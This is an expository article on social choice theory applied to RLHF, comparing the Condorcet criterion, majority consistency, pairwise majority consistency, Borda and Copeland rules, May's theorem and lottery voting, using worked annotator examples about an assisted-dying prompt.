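# The Condorcet winner criterion and majority consistency in choosing AI training objectives

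## Annotators as voters: what the two requirements say

The Condorcet winner criterion requires a voting method to choose an option whenever more than half of the voters prefer it to each of the other options, compared one at a time. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and political philosopher who disputed the point with his compatriot Jean-Charles de Borda. Majority consistency is a weaker standard, which requires that an option come first if more than half of the voters rank it first. Both belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision.

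In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply these standards to the training of AI models. Companies that build language models pay people, called annotators, to compare the models' outputs, and then train the models on those comparisons. Annotators often disagree about how a model should behave, but the training has to produce a single model. In the terms of voting theory, the annotators are voters, the possible responses are candidates, and the training procedure contains a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

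### From comparisons to a model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. With enough annotators, the developer can estimate P(y ≻ y′), the share of the population that prefers response y to response y′.

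The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The standard way to connect scores with comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. If one response leads by one point, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of annotators will prefer it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

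The last component is the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer trains it to produce high-reward responses and penalizes it for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r(y)), where β sets how strongly training favors high rewards.

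### Three responses to a contested question

Suppose a user asks whether the state should allow assisted dying. Response A answers directly, response B sets out the arguments on both sides, and response C declines to discuss it. Among the annotators, 51 per cent rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. The larger group wants a direct answer and likes a refusal least. The smaller group objects to the model taking sides and would rather it refused. Each cell of the table gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's.

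| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| **B** | 0.49 | – | 1.00 |
| **C** | 0.49 | 0.00 | – |

A is the majority favourite because 51 per cent put it first. It is also the Condorcet winner because the same 51 per cent prefer it to both B and C. These are shares of the whole population, but a real developer sees only a sample. A hundred annotators drawn at random would give A more votes than B only about 54 per cent of the time. The sample would need something like ten thousand annotators for A to beat B nearly every time.

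No single reward function can reproduce the table. A share of 0.51 for A over B requires a reward gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, and the share for A over C requires the same gap. B and C must then have equal rewards, which would mean that annotators split evenly between them, but every annotator prefers B. The fitted reward function must therefore misstate some of the shares, and the fitting procedure determines which ones. Under idealised conditions, it does so in line with Borda's rule, defined below.

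Even when the scores fit the annotators' preferences perfectly, some annotators lose out. Without C, a score gap of 0.04 between A and B matches the annotators' 51 to 49 split exactly. But if β is 100, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^4, or about 55. A policy that initially gave the two responses equally often would then give A about 98 per cent of the time.

This matters because the annotators may not all be trying to measure the same thing. If the question were whether a sum is correct, the 49 per cent would be making mistakes, and a statistical method that treats disagreement as noise would be a sensible way to find the right answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that questions of alignment are often different, because people can have legitimate differences rooted in their values or priorities. In those cases there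 is no hidden true reward for the fitting to recover. A procedure that puts A above B sides with one group against another, so it is fair to ask what rule it used.

### What the annotators might be choosing

A voting rule needs a list of options, and what belongs on that list is less obvious in AI training than in an election. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss several possibilities in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Most RLHF methods give annotators a small explicit set of responses to one prompt, as in the example. The options could instead be all possible responses, or all possible settings of the model's parameters, though Conitzer and colleagues consider a vote over parameters conceptually intractable. The options could also be probability distributions over responses, since language models already sample their responses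 randomly and it may be unfair to give everyone the same answer to a controversial question every time.

Ge and colleagues use voting to choose a whole reward function. Their candidates are pairs of a prompt and a response, and their voters rank these pairs. The rule must return a reward function, which then also scores responses that no annotator has seen. A majority requirement at this level applies only to the reward, which is an intermediate product. Suppose the reward model gives A, a direct answer, a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C, a refusal, a score of −1, so that the Condorcet winner comes first as required. Before training, the model refused 90 per cent of the time and gave A and B 5 per cent each. With β at 1, the trained policy still refuses in 64 per cent of cases and answers directly in 26 per cent. With β at 3, it answers directly in 91 per cent. The same ranking of rewards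 can therefore produce quite different behaviour, and Halpern and colleagues warn that good properties of a reward model need not carry over to the policy.

People could also choose among written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles (the "constitution"), and a language model uses them to judge outputs in place of human annotators. This removes much of the voting on individual responses, but people who disagree about responses will presumably also disagree about the principles, and someone still has to combine their views.

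Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers make the aggregation rule an explicit part of training. A jury of annotators ranks the responses to a prompt, and a stated rule merges the rankings into one before the reward model learns from it. In their example with 23 voters and three options, the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. Borda's rule puts C first, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first. A textbook chapter, Stanford University's *Aggregation*, treats the choice of method as itself a value judgement.

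Asking voters which rule they want is unlikely to settle the matter. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites studies of real elections in which voters favoured whichever rule helped their preferred candidate, and adds that social choice theorists have not reached a consensus either. In the assisted-dying example, 51 per cent would probably vote for a rule that selects A and 49 per cent for a rule that selects B. This is one reason to argue about general requirements on rules, which people can assess before they know whom a rule will favour.

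### The requirements, applied to the example

*Majority consistency* requires the output to rank an option first if more than half of the voters do. More than half rank A first, so A must come first, but B and C can follow in either order.

*Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It has the same effect here, since A is also the Condorcet winner. Some populations have no Condorcet winner. Their preferences may form a Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three annotators are enough to produce a cycle, and that no reward model can represent one.

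*Pairwise majority consistency*, or PMC, covers the whole ranking. Ge and colleagues define a PMC ranking as one that places a above b exactly when more than half of the voters do. If such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it, the rule must output it. In the table, the PMC ranking is A, B, C, because A wins both of its contests and B beats C. The condition that the reward model can express the ranking is a real restriction. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a very simple example, in which three responses are described by the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is a fixed multiple of that number. Such a reward can only rank the responses in increasing or decreasing order of their numbers, so it cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings.

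*Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, requires the output to rank a above b whenever every voter prefers a to b. All the annotators prefer B to C, so B must rank above C. The requirement doesn't determine where A ranks.

Those are requirements for testing a rule, while Borda's rule and the Copeland rule are procedures that produce an answer. Borda's rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and orders the options by their totals. With 100 annotators, A gets 51 points against B and 51 against C, for 102. B gets 49 against A and 100 against C, for 149. C gets 49, all against A. The Borda ranking is B, A, C. Averaging the shares along each row of the table gives the same ranking, with 0.51 for A, 0.745 for B and 0.245 for C.

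The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others each one beats by majority, regardless of the margins. A beats two, B beats one, and C beats none, so the ranking is A, B, C. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to a single majority verdict before they fit the reward, and this leads to Copeland's ranking.

The next table shows whether each of the two rankings meets the requirements. It also includes a third ranking (A, C, B), which neither rule produces but which helps distinguish the requirements.

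| Output ranking | Majority consistency | Condorcet consistency | PMC | Pareto optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Copeland) | met | met | met | met |
| B, A, C (Borda) | violated | violated | violated | met |
| A, C, B | met | met | violated | violated |

### How the requirements are related

Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency. If more than half of the voters rank an option first, they prefer it to every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner and a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose it.

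Majority consistency does not imply the Condorcet winner criterion, because a Condorcet winner can beat each rival with a different majority and so need not be the first choice of most voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, although only six voters rank C first. No candidate has a majority of first places, so majority consistency does not restrict who wins. Instant runoff always elects a majority favourite when there is one, but on these ballots it eliminates D and then C, and elects B.

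Where a PMC ranking exists and the reward model can express it, PMC is stricter than Condorcet consistency, because it puts the Condorcet winner first and also fixes the order of every option below it. This is why Ge and colleagues call PMC an extension of Condorcet consistency to rankings. But if there is a cycle anywhere among the options, the majority's preferences don't form a ranking, and PMC imposes no requirement.

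Four options are enough to show the gap. Let three annotators rank W, X, Y and Z as follows:

- W, X, Y, Z
- W, Y, Z, X
- Z, X, Y, W

Two of the three rank W first, so W beats each of the others by two votes to one. Among the others, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time again by two to one. W is plainly the Condorcet winner, and the majority favourite too. Yet because of the cycle below it there is no PMC ranking, and a rule could put W last without violating PMC. It would not violate Pareto optimality either, since there is no pair of options on which all three annotators agree. PMC therefore fails to imply even majority consistency. (With three options the problem cannot arise, ties aside: once one option beats the other two, only a single contest remains, and one contest cannot form a cycle.)

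The Copeland rule ranks W first because W beats three options and the others beat one each. The same is true of any Condorcet winner, since among m options it has m − 1 victories and any other option has at most m − 2. So the Copeland rule satisfies both Condorcet consistency and PMC, at least where the reward model can express every ranking, but its Condorcet consistency follows from the rule itself and not from PMC.

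Nasipuri and colleagues call Condorcet consistency a "weaker version of PMC", which their own Lemma 1 shows is not logically correct. If it were, any procedure that satisfied PMC would also satisfy Condorcet consistency. The lemma describes a procedure that enforces every majority verdict when there is no cycle, and only the unanimous ones when there is. They prove that this procedure always satisfies PMC but need not satisfy Condorcet consistency. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes a similar simplification by presenting PMC as the stronger demand. It also restates PMC for policies, requiring that a response higher in the majority's ranking receive at least as much probability as a lower one, so a policy that gave A, B and C a third each would pass.

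The gap matters beyond four-option examples. If the candidates are all the prompt–response pairs in a dataset, as in the framework of Ge and colleagues, a cycle among a few mediocre responses to one prompt means that majority consistency no longer requires a rule to follow any majority verdict on the other prompts. A developer who wants Condorcet winners to come first has to require that separately or use a procedure that discards only as many verdicts as it takes to break the cycles. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct such a procedure and show that it satisfies Condorcet consistency. Nothing beats a Condorcet winner, so no cycle passes through it, and the procedure never has to discard its victories.

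## Two responses to one prompt: the arguments for majority rule

With only two responses, many of the differences between voting rules disappear. If C, the refusal, is removed from the assisted-dying example, Borda's rule and the Copeland rule both rank A, the direct answer, above B, the balanced one, because 51 per cent of the annotators prefer A to B. Majority consistency and Condorcet consistency also become the same requirement. The developer still needs a reason to let 51 per cent prevail over 49 per cent. It could instead require a two-thirds majority before the model takes a side, give some annotators extra votes, or follow the choice of one annotator picked at random.

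Political theorists have offered several arguments for majority rule, but they had citizens and committee members in mind. A citizen votes on laws that will bind her, whereas companies often recruit annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork or Scale AI, and these annotators may never use the model. Conitzer and colleagues therefore distinguish the stakeholders, whom the system will affect, from the smaller group whose feedback the developer collects. They also point out that annotators choose according to set criteria, such as helpfulness, so their recorded choices may differ from their own preferences. The arguments below depend heavily on whether an annotator stands in for the people the model will affect or acts as a judge whom the company pays to get the answer right.

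### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets a short list of conditions. His paper is *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952), and Hansen (2009) sets out the proof in lecture slides of the same title. Each voter prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, and for every possible set of votes the rule must return A, B or a tie. It must also satisfy three conditions:

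- *Anonymity*: if two voters exchange their votes, the result stays the same, so only the numbers on each side matter.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if the result is A or a tie, and one voter then moves towards A while nobody else changes, the result must be A.

Majority rule meets all three conditions. To see why no other rule does, suppose that 100 annotators split 50 to 50 and the rule picks A. If they all switch sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick B. But the split is still 50 to 50, so anonymity requires the same result as before. The rule can't pick both, so it must declare a tie. If one annotator then moves from B to A, positive responsiveness requires A to win, and A keeps winning as more annotators move the same way. By neutrality, B wins whenever it has more votes.

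If any one of the conditions is dropped, other rules can satisfy the rest. Hansen gives an example for each condition: a rule that counts one voter's choice twice violates only anonymity, a rule that requires two-thirds support for A violates only neutrality, and a rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees violates only positive responsiveness. The theorem is therefore an argument for majority rule only if the conditions are reasonable, as Saunders (2010) points out in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*.

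Anonymity is attractive for citizens because it treats them as equals, but among annotators it can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of a model's users are under 40, but 80 per cent of the annotators are. If 60 per cent of the younger group and 30 per cent of the older group prefer A, A wins among the annotators with 54 per cent, although only 45 per cent of the users prefer it. A developer who gives the older annotators' votes extra weight breaks anonymity among annotators to treat users equally.

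Even among voters with an equal claim, fairness may not require full anonymity. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that a weaker form of May's anonymity condition allows many more rules that still give every voter the same role. For example, nine annotators could be split into three teams of three, with each team voting and the majority of teams deciding. All nine have the same role, yet four can outvote five if they form a majority in two of the teams.

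Neutrality has exceptions even in politics. According to Saunders, May himself noted that a society might want to entrench certain constitutional rights. A developer has a similar reason to favour caution when one response could help someone cause serious harm. A default is harder to justify in the assisted-dying case. A rule that favours the balanced answer gives the 49 per cent more influence than their numbers would, even though that answer may look like a natural default.

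In any case, standard RLHF is not neutral, because the trained policy depends partly on how often the model gave each response before training. With β at 1, the reward gap of 0.04 between A and B barely changes those frequencies, whichever response the majority prefers.

Positive responsiveness is the condition that theorists most often question. *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (Krukowski, 2023) notes that some consider it too strong, and works with a substitute. The condition requires that one vote be enough to break a tie, which is reasonable in an election because all the votes are counted. A developer has only a sample, and a lead of 51 to 49 among a hundred annotators is weak evidence about the population. Treating such a result as a tie would be sensible but would violate the condition. The theorem therefore applies most naturally to the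 preferences of everyone the model affects. It applies to annotators only to the extent that they are a representative sample of those people and the developer has no good reason to favour one response.

### The chance of getting one's way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considers what a single committee member gains from majority rule, which May's conditions do not cover. Before she knows what proposals will come up or what she will think of them, she has to choose how many votes a proposal needs to pass. She does not want the committee to reject a proposal she supports or adopt one she opposes. Rae assumes that every member is equally likely to vote for or against, independently of the others. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority rule then gives her the lowest chance of being on the losing side.

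In a committee of five, the member gets her way under majority rule if at least two of the other four agree with her. This happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of their votes. The same calculation gives her chances under the other thresholds.

| Votes needed to adopt a proposal | Member's chance of getting her way |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 53% |
| 2 of 5 | 63% |
| 3 of 5 | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 63% |
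| 5 of 5 | 53% |

The advantage shrinks as the group grows. With 101 members, majority rule gives each of them about a 54 per cent chance.

If we care only about the average member, we don't need the assumptions about independence and equal probability. The number of people who get their way is the size of the winning side, and majority rule always picks the larger side. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, compare majority rule with a two-thirds rule for nine voters. The rules give different results only when five voters favour the proposal and four oppose it, and in that case the two-thirds rule satisfies four people instead of five.

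Nakada and colleagues also offer an argument for someone who has no idea how people will vote. Their minimum standard is that at least one voter should get her way more than half the time. If a rule fails this standard, every voter would do at least as well under a rule that always made the opposite decision. Suppose any one of nine annotators can veto a direct answer, and on each prompt a different one does so while the other eight want it. Each annotator gets her way on one prompt in nine, but would get it on eight in nine under the opposite rule. With an odd number of voters, simple majority rule is the only deterministic rule that treats voters anonymously and meets the standard for every possible pattern of votes.

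The average can be good even when the distribution is unequal. If the same 51 people outvote the same 49 on every prompt, a person equally likely to be any of the hundred has a 51 per cent chance of getting her way, but the same 49 people lose every time. Rae considers differences in intensity theoretically intractable, so he also assumes that everyone cares equally about every issue.

The argument can apply to users, who do not know in advance what they will ask or which answers they will want. It does not apply directly to a paid annotator who will never use the model, because she gains nothing when it behaves as she prefers. If everyone must receive the same response to a prompt, a developer who follows the majority of users gives a randomly chosen user the best chance of receiving the one she prefers. That condition holds when a committee votes on a tax, which applies to all its members,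 but a model could give two users different responses, so that each gets the one she prefers without having to outvote the other.

### When one response is correct

Condorcet gave majority rule a different defence, now known as the jury theorem. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) presents a version in which one of two options really is better, and each voter independently identifies it with the same probability, greater than one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

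Suppose each annotator is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote among 11 annotators is then right about 75 per cent of the time, and one among 101 about 98 per cent. If the probability is 0.51, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 58 per cent of the time. If it is 0.4, the majority does worse than a single annotator, and with 101 annotators it is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

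This argument applies to annotators better than the others do. An annotator who takes the trouble to check can judge which of two responses states the current law on assisted dying correctly, whether or not she will ever use the model. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting about facts as one reason to expect more accurate feedback about truthfulness from a broader group.

But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that on one prompt in ten, the wrong response sounds so plausible that only 30 per cent of annotators choose correctly, while on the other prompts 63 per cent do. The average annotator is still right about 60 per cent of the time, but adding annotators will not make the majority right on more than about nine prompts in ten, because on the tenth they tend to make the same mistake.

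The argument also doesn't support equal votes when the developer knows that some annotators are more reliable. If one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, and all three vote independently, their majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. The developer would do better to follow the best annotator alone. If accuracy is the aim, majority rule makes most sense when annotators are about equally reliable or when nobody can tell which are better.

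A narrow majority is weak evidence of which response is correct. Suppose that each of 100 annotators is independently right with probability 0.6 and that, before they vote, both responses are equally likely to be correct. If they split 51 to 49, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69 per cent.

These calculations don't apply to the original disagreement about assisted dying if the two groups understand the facts but want different things. Saunders describes two groups of equal size and a choice about which gets three units of benefit and which gets two. The total is the same either way, and each group can reasonably prefer the larger share, but they still need a fair way to decide. A contested prompt may also mix fact and value. Annotators could disagree about whether a direct answer would influence vulnerable users, which is partly an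 empirical question, and about how much that influence should matter.

### Equal respect, or a vote drawn at random

Where there is no correct answer, philosophers often defend majority rule as a way to respect people who disagree. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues that it is a way to take each person's opinion seriously and give it equal weight. Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, considers giving everyone a vote part of respecting people as equals. The essay *Political Equality* bases a similar view on the principle that people should have equal shares of the means to influence collective decisions, including voting power.

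Saunders accepts equal influence for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to majority rule. His alternative is lottery voting, in which everyone votes and an official draws one ballot at random to decide the outcome. On the assisted-dying prompt, A would have a 51 per cent chance of winning and B 49 per cent. Each voter has the same chance of deciding the outcome. Unlike a coin toss between the two responses, lottery voting takes into account how many people supported each.

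May's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to rules that always return the same result for the same votes. Saunders argues that lottery voting keeps what people find attractive in May's conditions. Lottery voting favours no voter or option, and each extra vote for an option increases that option's chance of winning.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff objects that a lottery still gives people unequal chances of getting their way. If the split is 60 to 40, members of the larger group have a 60 per cent chance and members of the smaller group only 40 per cent. Saunders (2006) replies that this follows from treating each person equally, since a larger group holds more of the ballots.

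Lottery voting does satisfy fewer people on average than majority rule. With a split of 51 to 49, majority rule satisfies 51 per cent and a lottery satisfies 50.02 per cent on average (0.51 × 51 + 0.49 × 49). The difference is largest at 75 to 25, where the figures are 75 and 62.5 per cent. The Rae–Taylor argument therefore gives little reason to object to a lottery when opinion is almost evenly divided, which is also when a minority that gets nothing has the most to complain about. Saunders accepts that majority rule may well be the better choice where majorities change from one issue to the next. He recommends lotteries mainly for groups that expect to lose every time.

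A lottery could also hand the decision to extremists. Saunders suggests that courts could strike down unjust results, as they already can under majority rule, or that an option might need at least 10 per cent of the vote before it could win. These safeguards would matter even more for a language model, which can repeat the draw in every conversation. Over a million conversations, a response supported by one annotator in a thousand would appear about a thousand times, so the developer would have to exclude dangerous responses before the draw. In ordinary politics, an unlucky minority could lose every draw, a problem Saunders has to leave open. Repetition solves this problem for a language model. If the model drew a new ballot for each of 10,000 conversations about assisted dying, it would give the balanced answer in about 4,900 of them.

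It is less clear that annotators are owed this kind of respect. Theories of democracy often start from people's need for binding decisions when they live together and disagree. Marmor discusses such theories in *Authority Equality and Democracy* in asking what justifies majority rule. An outvoted citizen has to obey a law she opposed, which gives her a strong claim to an equal say, whereas an outvoted annotator may never encounter the result of her work. The people with a comparable claim are those who will use the model or live with its effects. The developer cannot meet that claim by counting annotators' votes equally if it did not recruit those people as annotators.

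### Majority rule as consent

May believed that his result extended to longer lists of options, because a group could settle each pair by majority vote. In a passage that Hansen quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow replied that this works only if the pairwise results form a consistent order. Arrow added that with more than two options, Borda's method of adding up ranks also satisfies May's conditions.

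Mahendra Prasad, in *Resolving Majority Rule's Irrationality*, responds to the problem of cycles by changing what majority rule means. He argues that since the 1950s, theorists have taken it to mean that a majority prefers one option to another. He finds an older idea in Locke, Rousseau, Condorcet and Rawls, that a majority consents to an option. One way to measure consent is approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. Approval totals cannot form a cycle, and Prasad claims that the arguments of May, Condorcet, and Rae and Taylor all extend to many options under the consent interpretation. He does not insist on approval voting, and his main conclusion is that preference is only one way to interpret majority rule.

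The change can matter even with two responses. Suppose the 51 annotators who prefer a direct answer (A) would also accept a balanced one (B), while the other 49 would accept only B. A then has 51 approvals and B has 100. A majority consents to each response, and approval voting selects B even though a majority prefers A. If all annotators approved only their favourite, A would win by 51 to 49. The result therefore depends on which responses annotators find acceptable. Ordinary comparison data does not record this, so a developer who wanted to use Prasad's reading would have to ask annotators whether they accept each response.

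Consent also means something different when the person giving it doesn't have to live with the result. A citizen who consents to a law accepts its authority over her, but a paid annotator who reports that a response is acceptable cannot consent for the model's users, who never authorized her to. Her approval is at best evidence of what they would accept, and it is better evidence the more closely the annotators resemble the users.

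## An election with 81 voters: Condorcet against Borda

With two options, Condorcet's method and Borda's both reduce to majority rule, so we can't use the arguments for majority rule to choose between them. In 1785 Condorcet published the standard test case, an election with 81 voters and three candidates. The letters below stand for his candidates, not for the three responses about assisted dying.

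| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. Borda's rule adds up each candidate's votes in its two contests. A gets 101 points (41 + 60), B gets 109 (40 + 69) and C gets 33 (21 + 12), so B wins.

No candidate has a majority of first-place votes. B has 39, A has 31 and C has 11. Majority consistency therefore does not restrict the result, and the dispute concerns only the Condorcet winner criterion.

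A can overtake B under a different points scheme only if a second place is worth more than a first. Both are last on 11 ballots, but B is first on 39 and second on 31, while A is first on 31 and second on 39. In comments that Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, Condorcet credited Borda's method to "a celebrated Geometer" whom he did not name, praised its simplicity, and objected that it could still produce a result contrary to the majority's opinion. Borda had defended equal steps between places by arguing that nothing suggests a voter prefers her first choice to her second more strongly than her second to her third.

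The problem can get worse with more options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1974 theorem by Peter Fishburn shows that for any number of candidates m ≥ 3, there are elections in which every such points system ranks at least m − 2 candidates above the Condorcet winner. With ten responses to a prompt, eight could rank above the Condorcet winner.

Borda's rule has advantages over other systems that award points for places. It never ranks an option that loses all its contests above a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its total is always above the average, which is 81 points here, while an option that loses every contest is always below the average. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) credits the mathematician Donald Saari with the observation that no other points system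 guarantees this ranking. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes* adds that any inconsistency between the rankings of different subsets of candidates that can occur under Borda's rule can also occur under every other points system.

### Reasons to elect A

If B wins, 41 of the 81 voters would rather have A, whereas if A wins, no majority prefers any other candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this stability. It is useful in a committee that can reopen its decisions, because a motion to replace B with A would pass. Annotators cannot propose motions, so in AI training the argument has to be about complaints instead. If a developer trains a model towards B, 41 of the people it consulted can complain that they would all rather have A, but if it switches to A, the other 40 can complain that they would all rather have B. It is hard to see why a difference of one person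 should matter so much if nothing else favours A.

A better argument is that under Borda's rule, the result between A and B depends on where voters place C. This violates Arrow's independence condition, under which the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. A majority vote between A and B satisfies the condition. On 70 of the 81 ballots, A and B are next to each other, and whichever is higher gains one point on the other. A is higher on 40 of these ballots and B on 30. On the other 11, C comes between them, so the gap is two points. B is higher on ten of those and A on one. B therefore gains 30 + 20 = 50 points and A gains 40 + 2 = 42, which accounts for B's lead of eight. If those 11 voters all moved C to the bottom without changing their order of A and B, A would win by one point.

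Defenders of Borda's rule answer that C's position is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers B to A, or A to B. A voter who ranks B, C, A has placed B further above A than one who ranks B, A, C. These defenders would replace Arrow's condition with a weaker one, under which the result between A and B may depend on which voters put C between them, but not on whether the other voters put C above both or below both. Borda's rule meets this condition.

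The number of steps between two options in a ranking is poor evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. A voter could rank B, C, A while finding all three almost equally good, and another could rank B, A, C while finding A intolerable. The number of steps also depends on what else is on the list, which is a particular problem in AI training because the developer generates the list.

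In the assisted-dying example, the direct answer wins under Borda's rule when the balanced one is its only rival, but loses once the refusal is added, even though every annotator ranks the refusal below the balanced answer. If the developer also adds a clumsier version of the direct answer, which every annotator ranks immediately below the original, the direct answer wins again, by 202 points to 198. No annotator changed her mind, yet the winner changed twice because of responses that no annotator ranked first. A developer who samples responses from a model may not notice which ones are near-copies. The direct answer is the Condorcet winner in all three cases, and this stability is probably the best reason to want the criterion in training.

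A Condorcet winner remains the Condorcet winner when an option that loses to it is added or removed. But a new option that beats it may create a cycle, and a rule's choice among the options in a cycle can depend on which other options are present. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, defends a majoritarian method and accepts that it violates Arrow's independence condition.

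### Which candidate is more likely to be best?

In 1988 the mathematician Peyton Young gave a statistical reading of Condorcet's theory, which extends the jury theorem from two options to whole rankings. Suppose there is a correct ranking of the candidates, and each voter independently identifies the better candidate in each pair with the same probability, greater than one half. The ranking most likely to be correct is then the one that agrees with the most individual votes on pairs. Kemeny's rule chooses this ranking, and it is the method Risse defends.

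The 81 voters cast 243 votes on pairs. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 170 of them (41 + 60 + 69), and B, A, C agrees with 169. No other ranking agrees with more than 130. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first, but on slight evidence. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the ranking A, B, C is only 1.5 times as likely to be correct as B, A, C, which is as much evidence as a single voter would provide.

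The most likely ranking also need not begin with the candidate most likely to be best. Risse reports that when p is close to one half, the Borda winner is the most likely to be best. In the 81-voter election, A is best if the correct ranking is A, B, C or A, C, B, which agree with 170 and 113 pairwise votes. B is best if the correct ranking is B, A, C or B, C, A, which agree with 169 and 130. If voters are barely better than chance, the weaker ranking in each pair still has a real probability of being correct, and B's agrees with 17 more votes than A's. If all six rankings are equally likely before the vote, B is more likely than A to be best when p is below about 0.515, and A is more likely when p is above it.

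This gives A some support when responses differ in accuracy and annotators are moderately competent. It gives A much less support when the responses are about assisted dying, where there may be no correct ranking.

### Saari's argument for B

The most influential argument against the Condorcet winner comes from Saari. He starts with three voters whose rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate has one first place, one second and one third, so the result should be a tie. Saari argues that if such a group favors no candidate, removing it from a larger electorate should not change who wins.

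Condorcet's electorate contains ten groups of this kind and one group that cycles in the opposite direction (A, C, B; C, B, A; B, A, C). Removing the 33 voters in these groups leaves 48, of whom 20 rank A, B, C and 28 rank B, A, C. All 48 put C last, and B beats A by eight votes.

The reply is that a group can be tied overall and still contain information about A and B. The next table shows where A's one-vote majority comes from.

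| Part of the electorate | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to A | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| One group of A, C, B; C, B, A; B, A, C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The remaining 48 voters | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| All 81 voters | 41 | 40 | +1 |

Among the 30 voters in the first row, A beats B by two to one. Saari discards that result because the same voters also prefer B to C and C to A by two to one, so the three majorities form a cycle. If these 30 were the whole electorate, the cycle would be a good reason to declare a tie. But the other 48 voters all put C last, so C is no longer a serious candidate once the groups are combined. It is then natural to count how the 30 voters choose between A and B, and 20 of them prefer A.

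Saari's argument thus needs a stronger premise than the one he starts with. People may agree that a cyclic group on its own should produce a tie without agreeing that adding it to other voters should never change the result. The Copeland rule, for example, declares a tie among the 30 but elects A when all 81 vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki that no Condorcet-consistent rule can ignore cyclic groups in every election. Condorcet's own numbers show why, since such a rule must elect B from the 48 voters outside the cyclic groups and A from all 81. Accepting Saari's stronger premise therefore means rejecting the Condorcet criterion, so the premise is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts the criterion.

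Saari adds a second kind of cancellation, in which two voters with opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A, should offset each other. Borda's method is the only one that produces ties for both kinds of group, according to a 2000 SIAM News article by Dana Mackenzie, quoted on the critical web page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. Majority contests already respect the second kind, because opposite rankings contribute one vote to each side of every pair, so the disagreement is entirely about cycles.

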